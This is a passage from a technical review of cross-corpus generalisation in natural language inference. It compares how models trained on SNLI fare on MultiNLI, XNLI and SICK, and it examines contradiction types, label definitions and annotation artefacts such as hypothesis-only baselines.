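| RoBERTa, base size | 91.4% | 80.2% | 11.2 |
| T5, base size | 89.7% | 81.4% | 8.3 |
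| RoBERTa, large | 92.6% | 85.0% | 7.6 |
| T5, large | 92.1% | 87.3% | 4.8 |

The models are within three points of each other on SNLI but up to 16 points apart on MultiNLI. The narrowness of SNLI can't explain these differences, because every model was trained on the same captions. RoBERTa has almost the same architecture as BERT and owes its advantage mainly to longer pretraining on much more text. Its lead of nearly seven points over BERT on MultiNLI at base size suggests that pretraining can make up for part of what the captions lack. This fits the guess that XLM-RoBERTa did best in the German study because of its extensive pretraining.

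T5's lead may come partly from earlier training on MultiNLI. The standard T5 models that Google released had already been trained on several labelled tasks, including MultiNLI. If Dutt and colleagues started from those models, T5 had been trained on MultiNLI before it was trained on SNLI. Their results with LoRA, a method that leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, are consistent with this. With LoRA, BERT-base scored 59.2% on MultiNLI, 14 points below its score with ordinary fine-tuning. T5-base lost less than a point on MultiNLI and T5-large did slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning, although both scored lower on SNLI. A model that had already learned MultiNLI would behave this way, because LoRA overwrites less of what it learned.

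Dutt and colleagues also found that models which did well on one test set tended to do well on the others. The rank correlation was at least 0.67 between any two test sets and 0.82 between SNLI and matched MultiNLI. They concluded that a model generalises to about the same degree in most situations.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, disagree because the two groups held different things constant. A large, well-pretrained model beats a small one on nearly every test set, which is enough to produce high correlations across 72 models of varying quality. Boglioni and colleagues instead followed each model through its fine-tuning and saved its scores at many points. At each point, they predicted the model's score on each outside test set from its accuracy on its training corpus, and subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. They then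 checked whether these differences rose and fell together across test sets. They found no consistent pattern, and the same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.

They trained OPT and OLMo 2 models on just 128 pairs and left out the neutral label, so guessing gets 50%. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MultiNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The largest OLMo 2 model scored 84.1% on MultiNLI and 69.6% on PAWS. Someone who saw only the MultiNLI scores would have expected the two models to do about equally well on other corpora. Similarly, the German study's one low score on XNLI isn't enough to predict how its models would do on annual reports or news.

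The experiment also tested transfer in both directions. OPT's score drops 10.1 points from SNLI to MultiNLI, of which 7.1 points come from the harder test and 3.0 from transfer. The transfer loss is small, though it is within the variation between the three runs, and Boglioni and colleagues used so few training pairs that the model had little chance to learn patterns specific to either corpus. Dropping the neutral label may also have reduced the loss, since it removes disputes about the boundary between neutral and contradiction.

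Small models trained on MultiNLI still lose accuracy on SNLI. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) used distillation, which trains small models to imitate larger ones, on MultiNLI. With the standard method, a DeBERTa encoder of 71 million parameters scored 82.0% on MultiNLI and 78.3% on SNLI, and a small Qwen2.5 language model scored 81.9% and 78.3%. These drops are about the same as BERT's 3.6-point drop in the earlier experiment, where the transfer loss was 10 points. Kannangara and Dutta didn't train any model on SNLI, so the transfer loss in their results can't be separated from the difference in difficulty between the corpora.

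### Language models before and after training on SNLI

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, compared encoders trained on all of SNLI with commercial language models fine-tuned on 10,000 SNLI pairs. They mainly wanted to choose better training pairs, but their baselines are the best recent evidence on plain SNLI training.

DeBERTa-large, the strongest encoder they tested, scored 93.1% on SNLI and 87.8% on matched MultiNLI. Its drop of 5.4 points is about a third of BERT's in 2019. It scored 37.1% on the third and final round of ANLI, an adversarial corpus for which people wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. With three labels, 37.1% is barely better than guessing, and RoBERTa-large did worse than guessing with 28.3%. A model can score below chance when the test set was designed to fool models of the same kind.

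So the same model, trained on one corpus, drops by 5 points or 56 points depending on the test set. The drop on ANLI can't measure missing topics, because ANLI's writers were looking for any kind of weakness.

For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Stacey and colleagues also measured accuracy before fine-tuning:

| Test set | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after | Gemini 2.0 Flash before | Gemini 2.0 Flash after |
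|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.0% | 92.5% | 82.4% | 92.6% |
| MultiNLI matched | 84.6% | 86.9% | 83.2% | 88.3% |
| SciTail (school science) | 84.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 77.0% | 66.0% | 79.7% | 72.7% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 58.3% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 61.5% |
| Average of the six hardest sets | 64.8% | 59.6% | 76.9% | 65.9% |

The MultiNLI row is the most relevant to the German result. Fine-tuning on captions raised both models' accuracy on MultiNLI, by 2.3 and 5.1 points. Yet GPT-4o-mini's accuracy drop from SNLI to MultiNLI grew from 0.4 points to 5.5, because its SNLI score rose more. The size of the drop alone therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning hurt the model on MultiNLI.

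After fine-tuning on SNLI, GPT-4o-mini lost 12 points on SciTail, which tests statements from science exams. Its SciTail score fell as the training set grew, from 76.5% after 5,000 SNLI pairs to 69.7% after 20,000. Gemini lost 11 points on average over the six hardest test sets. Stacey and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning raises accuracy on the training corpus but lowers it on difficult outside data.

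The drop in accuracy after fine-tuning may be smaller than this comparison suggests, for two reasons. First, before fine-tuning, the models' prompts included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. The fine-tuned models learned from pairs with bare labels and presumably answered without reasoning, so the drop on ANLI may come partly from losing the reasoning. Second, Stacey and colleagues counted a test set as hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. Choosing sets this way exaggerates that model's drop, but it doesn't explain Gemini's larger drop on the same sets, since Gemini's scores were not used to choose them.

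Stacey and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using encoders as baselines for this kind of work. Their evidence is strong on ANLI, where Gemini fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs beat DeBERTa-large by 20 to 24 points in every round, but weak on MultiNLI, where DeBERTa-large's 87.8% lies between the two language models' scores. They also acknowledge that the language models' pretraining data may have included some of the test sets, which would inflate those models' scores.

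They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs, and this version scored 90.7% on matched MultiNLI and 91.4% on SNLI. Of the SNLI-trained version's 5.5-point drop on MultiNLI, 1.7 points are due to the harder test and 3.8 to transfer loss. The MultiNLI-trained version scored 0.7 points higher on SNLI than on MultiNLI, with a transfer loss of 1.1 points.

GPT-4o-mini's larger transfer loss is therefore in the opposite direction from that of all six models in 2019. Training on captions transfers worse, as the German group's explanation predicts. This comparison is also fairer than the 2019 one because both training sets are the same size. But the effect is less than half of BERT's, and four points is too little to explain a collapse on new data.

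Training on MultiNLI didn't always give better results than training on SNLI. The MultiNLI version of the model scored 85.6% on SciTail, 13 points above the SNLI version, but it averaged 56.8% on the six hardest sets, about three points below the SNLI version. If training on more genres gave a model a broader command of inference, the MultiNLI version should have done better on those sets too.

### Current models with no NLI training

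Newer language models can do the task from an instruction alone, which removes the training corpus from the experiment altogether. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, returned to the subject with eight such models. Most of their paper concerns what happens when they delete words from the pairs, but they also report accuracy on intact text:

| Model | MultiNLI matched | ANLI, average of three rounds |
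|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8% | 77.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% |

For comparison, they fine-tuned the base-size RoBERTa on MultiNLI itself, and it scored 87.8%. Three of the models in the table scored higher without any NLI training. The RoBERTa score also makes it possible to split the 11.2-point drop that Dutt and colleagues found for the same type of model into 3.6 points for the harder test and 7.6 points of transfer loss, close to BERT's 8.5. This split is approximate because the figures behind it come from different laboratories with slightly different training settings.

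The table is evidence against the idea that MultiNLI accuracy measures how well a model draws inferences. Grok 4.7 is the best of the eight models on ANLI and the second worst on MultiNLI, although it was tested on only the first 400 items of each task. Muse Glimmer's low score is partly due to a tendency to favor one answer regardless of the input, which a little fine-tuning on almost any balanced corpus would probably correct. Correcting a similar tendency may be part of why SNLI training improved GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on MultiNLI.

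Wholesale memorisation of the test pairs is unlikely to explain the high scores, although MultiNLI has been online since 2017. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for the text of the test pairs and found at most 4% of the long hypotheses. The search would have missed copies in another format or wording, so it doesn't rule out wholesale memorisation.

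They also built new pairs that could not have been in any model's training data, because the premises are Wikipedia sentences from after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, and volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answer. All eight models scored at least 98% on 168 pairs in the style of MultiNLI. The models scored between 93% and 98% on 148 pairs written to avoid known giveaways, such as negation in contradictions.

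Even Grok 4.7 and Muse Glimmer, which scored around 70% on MultiNLI, labeled nearly all of the new pairs correctly. The new pairs are easier, partly because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those on which every volunteer agreed with the intended label, though most pairs had just one volunteer. MultiNLI's labels are majority votes, and all five people agreed on only 58% of the pairs they checked. Many of the models' mistakes on MultiNLI are probably on pairs that people dispute too. A model trained on MultiNLI can learn how its workers usually label such pairs, but a model trained on SNLI can't, so the points it loses on them count as transfer loss even if it fully understands both sentences.

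## Comparisons of what the corpora contain

Anyone can check part of the German group's explanation by reading the corpora and counting, without training a model. If SNLI is too narrow, XNLI must contain topics and contradiction types that SNLI lacks.

### Topics, length and wording

All of SNLI's premises describe photos. Most of XNLI's sources deal with things that photos don't show, such as why a charity needs money or what air traffic controllers knew on the morning of 11 September 2001. Williams and colleagues chose the ten sources for variety, but several are narrow. The Oxford University Press genre consists of five books on the textile industry and child development, and a training corpus could cover most everyday topics without including anything about textile mills. The telephone calls all date from 1990 and 1991.

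SNLI has shorter premises and hypotheses on average than the other corpora, but the difference in premise length depends on genre. Bowman and colleagues report a mean hypothesis length of 8.3 tokens for SNLI, and Conneau and colleagues count 10.8 in the German part of XNLI. MultiNLI's fiction premises average 14.4 words, almost the same as SNLI's image captions, while its travel premises average 24.9. After training on MultiNLI, ESIM scored 73.0% on fiction and 73.7% on travel, so shorter premises didn't make the task easier for it. Fragments are also common outside captions. An automatic parser found a complete sentence in 74% of SNLI's premises and in 71% of MultiNLI's telephone premises.

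The wording differs far more. Williams and colleagues tagged the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets with the parser and word lists, then counted the pairs that contain each kind of word. Quantifiers, such as "many", "all" and "few", occur in 33% of SNLI pairs and 63% of MultiNLI pairs.

Some of that gap comes from length, because a longer pair has more chances to contain any given word. An SNLI pair has about 22 tokens, and an English XNLI pair, which follows the MultiNLI recipe, has about 32. If every token has the same chance p of being a quantifier, a pair of n tokens contains at least one with probability

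1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A rate that gives 33% at SNLI's length gives 44% at XNLI's. The fourth column of the table shows the same calculation for other kinds of word, and the last column shows the accuracy of ESIM, trained on MultiNLI, on the MultiNLI pairs that contain them.

| Words in the pair | SNLI | MultiNLI | Expected from length alone | ESIM on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 34% | 68% | 45% | 73% |
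| Quantifiers | 33% | 63% | 44% | 73% |
| Time terms ("then", "today") | 19% | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| Negation | 5% | 31% | 7% | 75% |
| Comparatives and superlatives | 3% | 17% | 4% | 69% |
| Modal verbs ("should", "might") | under 1% | 28% | under 2% | 72% |
| Belief verbs ("know", "think") | under 1% | 19% | under 2% | 71% |
| Discourse markers ("however", "despite") | under 1% | 14% | under 2% | 70% |

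Differences in length account for about a third of the gap in quantifiers and almost none of the gap in negation or modal verbs, so the German group was right that SNLI leaves out much of what XNLI contains.

The missing words don't necessarily cause the errors. ESIM averaged about 72% on MultiNLI and stayed within about three points of that for every tag, so these words aren't especially hard for a model that has seen them in training. Testing whether they cause the errors would require an SNLI-trained model's accuracy on the same tagged pairs, but Williams and colleagues report it only for models trained on MultiNLI. Any single gap can also explain only a limited share of the errors. Modal verbs occur in 28% of MultiNLI pairs, so they could account for BERT's whole 8.5-point transfer loss after training on captions only if BERT lost 30 points on pairs with a modal verb and nothing on the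 rest.

### Seven types of contradiction

Word counts are a poor guide to contradictions, since both sentences in a pair can contain "not" and conflict over something else. The usual scheme for sorting contradictions by what causes them comes from de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning's *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008). They derived it from the data of the early Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) shared challenges and from 131 contradictory pairs they collected from news, Wikipedia and similar sources. The table gives a shortened example of each type, with its share of the 80 contradictions in one RTE development set (RTE-3) and of the 131 collected pairs.

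| Type | Example | RTE-3 | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Capital punishment is a catalyst for crime / a deterrent to crime | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| Negation | Juries, not judges, must impose death sentences / only judges can | 8.8% | 17.6% |
| Number | An explosion killed more than 50 civilians / 28 are confirmed dead | 8.8% | 29.0% |
| Factive or modal wording | The bombers did not manage to enter the embassy / they entered it | 5.0% | 6.9% |
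| Sentence structure | Santer succeeded Delors / Delors succeeded Santer | 16.3% | 3.1% |
| Lexical contrast | A commission said a minister did nothing wrong / it accuses her | 18.8% | 21.4% |
| World knowledge | Microsoft opened a foreign branch in 1989 / Microsoft was founded in 1989 | 27.5% | 13.0% |

The embassy example depends on "manage", one of a group of verbs whose meaning determines whether the action they introduce happened. The full Microsoft example describes the branch as one of the company's first abroad, and a reader has to know that companies usually exist for a while before they open foreign branches.

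De Marneffe and colleagues consider the first three types easy because a program can often find them with word lists and number matching. These types make up 56% of the collected pairs but only 33% of RTE-3. The samples are small (the 8.8% for numbers in RTE-3 is seven pairs), but the gap between 56% and 33% is unlikely to be due to chance. De Marneffe and colleagues suggest that numbers are so common in the collected pairs because, in news, death tolls rise as reports come in and rival parties describe the same event differently.

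Photo captions allow all seven types of contradiction, even though they have no death tolls to update and no rival parties. When Pielka and colleagues generated contradictions from SNLI captions in 2023, they could change "blond" to "brunet", turn two women into three, insert a "not", or write that smiling children forgot to smile. In their structural example, they changed a couple playing with a little boy to a couple playing with a dog. In their example of lexical contrast, two women hug goodbye after lunch in the caption and leave without a word in the hypothesis.

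SNLI's workers seem to have used a narrower range of contradictions. Bowman and colleagues show a few randomly chosen pairs, and both contradictions among them replace one activity or scene with another. In one, a man inspects a uniform in the premise and sleeps in the hypothesis. In the other, the premise describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. The 2008 scheme doesn't clearly cover such pairs. "Inspect" and "sleep" aren't antonyms, but nobody does both at once, so the conflict falls somewhere between lexical contrast and world knowledge.

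A caption corpus tends to contain incompatible activities, antonyms, and differences in colour or number. It contains little negation and hardly any factive or modal wording, given how rare modal and belief verbs are in SNLI. The world knowledge it draws on is mostly about bodies and objects, and rarely about dates or institutions.

Automatic counts suggest that negation is less common in SNLI's contradictions than in MultiNLI's. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) reports an antonym pair in 12.2% of SNLI's contradictions and a difference in negation in 3.3%. For a rough comparison, MultiNLI's tags show negation words in 31% of its pairs. Of those pairs, 48% are contradictions, which comes to 15% of all pairs and about 45% of the contradictions. In SNLI only 5% of pairs contain a negation word, so even if all of them were contradictions,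 they would make up no more than 15% of SNLI's contradictions.

Negation is the clearest measured difference between the contradictions in the two corpora, but it is also among the easier types of contradiction for both the 2008 system and ESIM trained on MultiNLI. A model trained on captions may have more trouble with negation because its training data contains so few examples.

### What counts as a contradiction

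Two corpora can also label the same sentences differently. In logic, two sentences contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. De Marneffe and colleagues found that rule too strict to be useful, so they labeled a pair a contradiction if the two sentences were extremely unlikely to both be true. In their data, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold a boat to the other.

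They also required both texts to concern the same event, which annotators judged from the context. One of their pairs reports an attack on Iraqi soldiers near Beiji on a Friday and another near Adhaim on a Saturday. Such attacks were frequent at the time, so the reports don't conflict. But a sentence that puts Kennedy's assassination in Texas conflicts with one that puts it in Washington, because both must concern the same event.

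SNLI assumes that both sentences in a pair describe the same photo, so it treats a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic as one boat, and the pair is a contradiction. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) point out in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* that the older RTE corpora don't assume a shared event and would treat such pairs as neutral. Their example is a president who visits Alabama in one sentence and Mississippi in the other.

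SICK, the small corpus on which SNLI-trained models did worst, comes closer to strict logic. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis give an example in which one sentence has a bunch of men playing rugby on a muddy field and the other has some men idling. SICK labels the pair neutral, since other men may be idling elsewhere, but BERT trained on MultiNLI answered "contradiction". It made the same error on a pair in which a cowboy corners a barrel on horseback in one sentence and a cowgirl does so in the other. SICK doesn't apply this rule consistently, though. It labels a pair about a blond child and a dark-haired child going down a slide a contradiction, although both children could be at the same playground.

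XNLI should differ from SNLI much less than SICK does, because XNLI's workers used MultiNLI's prompts, which also tie the hypothesis to one event. In practice, though, it is harder to tell what belongs to an event in a government report than what belongs to a photo. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists the causes of conflicting labels in a sample that includes MultiNLI pairs on which only two of five annotators agreed. One cause is doubt about whether the two sentences refer to the same thing. In one pair, the first sentence describes vendors cramming the streets with shrine offerings, and the second describes vendors lining the streets with torches and fires. The sentences describe the same event only if they refer to the same vendors.

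Clearer instructions raise agreement between annotators but don't remove all disagreement. In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues gave 100 pairs from SNLI and SICK to nine students in three groups of three. One group received SNLI's instructions, another a more detailed version that deals with shared reference, and the third almost none. Their agreement scores were respectively 72, 77 and 51 on pairs the researchers had picked as clear, and 52, 53 and 39 on pairs they had picked as controversial. The detailed instructions therefore led to barely more agreement on the controversial pairs than SNLI's did, though with such small groups only the large differences mean much.

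Differing label definitions and missing types of contradiction are separate explanations, and they predict different mistakes. If SNLI lacks a type of contradiction, a model trained on it should label contradictions of that type as neutral or entailed. If the labels mean different things, the model should predict contradiction where the other corpus has "neutral", even on familiar topics, as BERT did on SICK's captions. Researchers could separate the two by relabelling a sample of the model's errors under SNLI's rule. If the model's answer is correct under that rule, the error comes from the difference in definitions, and adding more types of contradiction to the training data would not have prevented it.

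### Published counts of contradiction types

No published study seems to have sorted the contradictions in both SNLI and XNLI by a single scheme, so the German group's claim about types remains unchecked. The nearest count for XNLI is in *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance* (K, Sathe and colleagues, 2021), which tagged 1,435 pairs, of all three labels, with the kinds of reasoning each requires. Negation matters in 17% of the pairs, words like "and" or "or" in 15%, space or time in 14%, outside knowledge in 11% and cause and effect in 4%. The other kinds of reasoning aside, 45% of the pairs need none of these.

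They also used TaxiNLI, a set of 10,071 MultiNLI pairs that other researchers had tagged under the same scheme. XNLI follows the MultiNLI procedure, so the shares in the two corpora should be close. They are close for negation (14% in MultiNLI) and for "and" or "or" (16%). But the share for cause and effect is 23% in MultiNLI, more than five times its share in XNLI. A real difference that large would be surprising between two corpora built the same way, so the two groups of annotators probably understood the category differently.

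K and colleagues also asked native speakers of Hindi, Spanish and Swahili to re-tag 200 machine-translated pairs, and the F1 scores against the English tags were only 0.21 to 0.25. Poor translations caused only some of the mismatch. For "I'm from New York" and "I'm from Texas", which had a perfect Swahili translation, one annotator relied on distance and the other on general knowledge. Annotators may disagree on types that depend on how a person reasons, even though they agree on types visible in the wording, such as negation.

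*LiTEx* (2025) sorts people's explanations for the labels of 1,002 SNLI items into two main classes, reasoning from the text alone and reasoning from world knowledge. It classifies the explanation rather than the conflict, so its counts aren't directly comparable with those for XNLI. Automatic tagging would allow much larger samples, but the best model assigned the *LiTEx* categories correctly only about 70% of the time.

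According to *LoNLI* (2021), TaxiNLI dropped mathematical reasoning from its scheme because pilot studies found few MultiNLI pairs that needed it. Numeric contradictions may be more common in MultiNLI than this suggests, since spotting a mismatch between two figures doesn't take arithmetic. Even so, other collections may contain more of them. They account for 29% of the contradictions that de Marneffe and colleagues collected, and Pielka and colleagues note that contradictions in financial reports are more often numeric and lexical. XNLI may therefore be a poor sample of the annual reports that Pielka and colleagues hoped to check, and a model trained on a corpus with XNLI's mix of contradiction types could still be unprepared for them.

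### Computing coverage

A direct comparison would start with a random sample of contradictions from each corpus. The same people should tag both samples with the seven types, in mixed order, since so much depends on who does the tagging. Let pₖ be the share of type k among SNLI's contradictions, qₖ its share among XNLI's, and aₖ the model's accuracy on SNLI's contradictions of that type. The model's accuracy on all of SNLI's contradictions is then Σ pₖaₖ. Reweighting by XNLI's shares gives

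predicted accuracy on XNLI's contradictions = Σ qₖaₖ.

This is the accuracy we would expect if XNLI differed from SNLI only in its mix of types. The following example uses invented numbers and, for brevity, four groups in place of the seven types.

| Type (all figures invented) | Share in SNLI | Share in XNLI | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym or negation | 20% | 40% | 95% | 90% |
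| Number | 10% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Lexical contrast or structure | 60% | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Factive, modal or world knowledge | 10% | 30% | 60% | 50% |

On SNLI the model finds 0.2 × 95 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.6 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 88% of the contradictions. With XNLI's mix of contradiction types, the same accuracies would give 38 + 9 + 18 + 18 = 83%. The model actually finds 36 + 8 + 16 + 15 = 75% of XNLI's contradictions. The different mix accounts for 5 points of the 13-point drop, and lower accuracy within types accounts for the other 8. Longer sentences, unfamiliar topics, translation or different labelling habits could explain the lower accuracy.

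A big difference in content can also be harmless. In the invented figures, XNLI has twice as many contradictions from antonyms and negation as SNLI, but the model is good at them, so the extra ones raise its predicted score. The score falls because XNLI has a larger share of the type on which the model was already weak.

With real data, the shares are easier to estimate than the accuracies. If a type makes up 10% of contradictions, a sample of 400 is enough to estimate its share to within about three points. But the sample contains only 40 pairs of that type, and an accuracy of 60% on 40 pairs is uncertain by 15 points either way. Tagging all 3,236 contradictions in SNLI's test set would reduce that to about 5 points. The formula fails for types that never occur in SNLI, because there is no accuracy to reweight. This is a problem because the German group had these types in mind. The calculation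 also leaves out false alarms, which can only occur on the two thirds of XNLI's pairs that aren't contradictions. Those pairs need their own types and weights.

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of reweighting from SNLI to MultiNLI, though not with contradiction types. The aim was to predict a model's accuracy on a new corpus without labelling it. The researchers sorted the pairs into groups, estimated how much more or less common each group is in MultiNLI than in SNLI, and weighted the SNLI results accordingly. Three of the groups were based on which label the model predicted and six on how uncertain it was. Across eight ready-made models, unweighted SNLI accuracy differed from MultiNLI accuracy by 6.2 points on average and 15.6 at worst. The reweighted estimate was off by 3.6 points on average and 5.9 at worst.

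So reweighting can work between these two corpora, but groups based on a model's uncertainty don't identify which sentences cause the errors. The accuracy of the estimate also depends heavily on the choice of groups. In a harder test, on pairs whose hypotheses reuse the words of the premise, the average error of Chen and colleagues' estimate fell from 16.9 points with one group to 0.6 with a fuller set. Their method assumes that every relevant group in the new corpus occurs in the old one, and that a given pair would receive the same label in both. The pair about the two boats violates the second assumption whenever the new corpus doesn't share SNLI's rule about events.

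### From a gap in content to a cause of errors

Reweighting shows where a model's errors fall, but not why they occur. In the invented table, the model finds only half of XNLI's factive, modal and world-knowledge contradictions, and SNLI has few of these. The cause looks like SNLI's poor coverage, but these contradictions may also be hard in themselves. Measuring transfer loss separately for each type would help to distinguish the two explanations. If coverage is the cause, the loss should be largest for the types that are rarest in SNLI.

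Glockner and colleagues found that ESIM trained on SNLI was better at recognising contradictions between single words when the same word pairs were more common in SNLI's training contradictions. They replaced one word in SNLI premises to make hypotheses, then grouped the contradictions by how often SNLI's training contradictions had one word of the pair in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. ESIM's accuracy was 40.2% for pairs that never occurred there, 70.6% for those that occurred one to four times, 91.4% for five to nine times and 98.5% for a hundred or more. It scored 96.1% on colours, which captions often mention, and 3.3% on planets.

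ESIM may instead have failed on some rare word pairs because it could hardly tell the words apart. Words such as "fifth" and "sixteenth" rarely appear together in captions, but their word vectors are also very similar, because people use them in the same contexts. Another model in the study, whose word vectors stayed fixed during training, got 46.2% right on the least similar of the contradicting word pairs examined and 20.2% on the most similar. Both models started from pretrained vectors for single words. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa were pretrained on whole sentences and may already have learned to distinguish Mars from Venus, so a word pair missing from the training data could affect them much less.

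## Tests that expose what a model has learned

A model can fail on a new corpus because its training data lacked something, which is probably why ESIM failed on planets, or because it learned a pattern that holds only in that data. If SNLI's workers tended to write "nobody" when they needed a false sentence, a network can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears, without comparing the two sentences. Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artefact. They look for artefacts by giving a classifier only the hypothesis, or by writing challenge sets, which are collections of sentence pairs that either isolate one kind of inference or make a suspected shortcut give the wrong answer.

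### Guessing the label without the premise

The correct label for a hypothesis depends on its premise. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption about dogs running through a field, but it follows from a caption about a cat and a dog sitting on a sofa. A classifier that reads only hypotheses should therefore do no better than a program that always gives the most common label. Such a program scores about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI.

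In 2018, three groups trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone, and all three did far better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a classifier that looks only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a recurrent network. Tsuchiya, in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, needed only naive Bayes, which estimates each label's probability from how often the hypothesis's words occur under that label. Saxon and colleagues later repeated the test with the large RoBERTa model.

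| Classifier that sees only the hypothesis | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 34% | 35% |
| Naive Bayes (Tsuchiya) | 63.3% | not tested |
| Words and word pairs (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 52–54% |
| Recurrent network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | about 55% |
| RoBERTa-large (Saxon and colleagues) | 71.6% | 60–61% |

A classifier would get 67% on SNLI if half of the hypotheses gave their label away completely and it guessed on the rest. The same classifier's score on MultiNLI corresponds to just under 30% of hypotheses giving their label away.

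In reality the clues are many and mostly weak. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they go with one label, and these are some of the strongest:

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, animal, instrument, least | some, something, sometimes, various |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, cat, tv | never, nothing, no |

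The lists suggest that workers wrote true sentences by replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least", and neutral ones by adding a detail or motive that the caption leaves out. An easy way to contradict a caption about somebody doing something is to say that the person is asleep, and three of the ten strongest contradiction words that Poliak and colleagues list for SNLI refer to sleeping. "Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photos show dogs.

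The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven tokens or fewer, and half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral.

Gururangan and colleagues trace part of this to the instructions Bowman and colleagues gave their workers. The example in those instructions, about two dogs in a field, uses "animals" and "outdoors" in the true sentence and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one.

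The classifiers reach 63% to 72% accuracy by combining many word clues, none of which accounts for much alone. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) counts words in about 134,000 of SNLI's training hypotheses. Among words that appear with one label at least 80% of the time, the most common is "sleeping", which occurs 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. "Nobody" occurs 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions.

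SNLI's hypotheses do not give away their labels because the corpus is about photo captions. SICK also draws on Flickr captions, and only 0.15% of the words in its test pairs are missing from SNLI's training pairs. Yet Tsuchiya's method, which reads only the hypothesis, scored 56.7% on SICK, the same as always answering "neutral". SICK's builders made its sentences by applying rules to existing ones, so nobody had to invent a false sentence. Poliak and colleagues also found no leak in another caption corpus, whose builders made the hypotheses by simplifying existing captions. RoBERTa-large did find a small leak in SICK, scoring four points above always answering "neutral", but SNLI's leak is about nine times as large.

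### Whether models use the clues

A corpus can contain a leak that a model reading both sentences doesn't rely on. To test for this reliance, Tsuchiya trained two recurrent networks normally on SNLI, then replaced every word of the test premises with the symbol for an unknown word. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 54.1% for one network and from 81.4% to 48.6% for the other. Nearly all of their remaining gain over chance came from pairs that naive Bayes had also labelled correctly. On the other pairs they scored about 34%, which is chance level.

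Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "Easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only program had classified correctly, and "Hard" pairs, which it had not. ESIM trained on SNLI scored 92.6% on the Easy pairs and 71.3% on the Hard ones. They concluded that researchers had overestimated their models.

The split exaggerates the effect somewhat. A hypothesis that follows the usual habits may also be simple, so some Easy pairs would be easy even for a model that ignored the clues. The Hard pairs also contain artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that once the typical contradictions with "no" are gone, the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. *Don't Learn, Ground*, a 2025 study of inference with generated images, nevertheless uses the Hard pairs as a set without such clues.

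The figures also help with a question left over from the cross-corpus experiments, which is why models score lower on MultiNLI even when they train on it. ESIM got 85.8% on SNLI and 74.1% on matched MultiNLI. On MultiNLI it scored 86.2% on the Easy pairs and 59.3% on the Hard ones, but only 54% of the pairs are Easy, against 67% in SNLI. With SNLI's share of Easy pairs, ESIM's score on MultiNLI would be

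0.67 × 86.2 + 0.33 × 59.3 ≈ 77%.

SNLI's larger leak explains about three points of the twelve-point gap between the two corpora. The rest comes from pairs that are harder for other reasons.

### The leak in XNLI

XNLI's hypotheses also give away some of the labels. Saxon and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa on only the hypotheses of English MultiNLI and tested it on XNLI's hypotheses in the 14 other languages, where it scored 55.0%, compared with 33.3% for chance. Since the test data contains no English words, they concluded that the labels are partly revealed by what people choose to write, not only by their wording. That may be right, but the result could also come from wording, because XLM-RoBERTa represents words with the same meaning similarly across languages. A network that has learned to link "never" with contradiction can apply that link to the German "nie".

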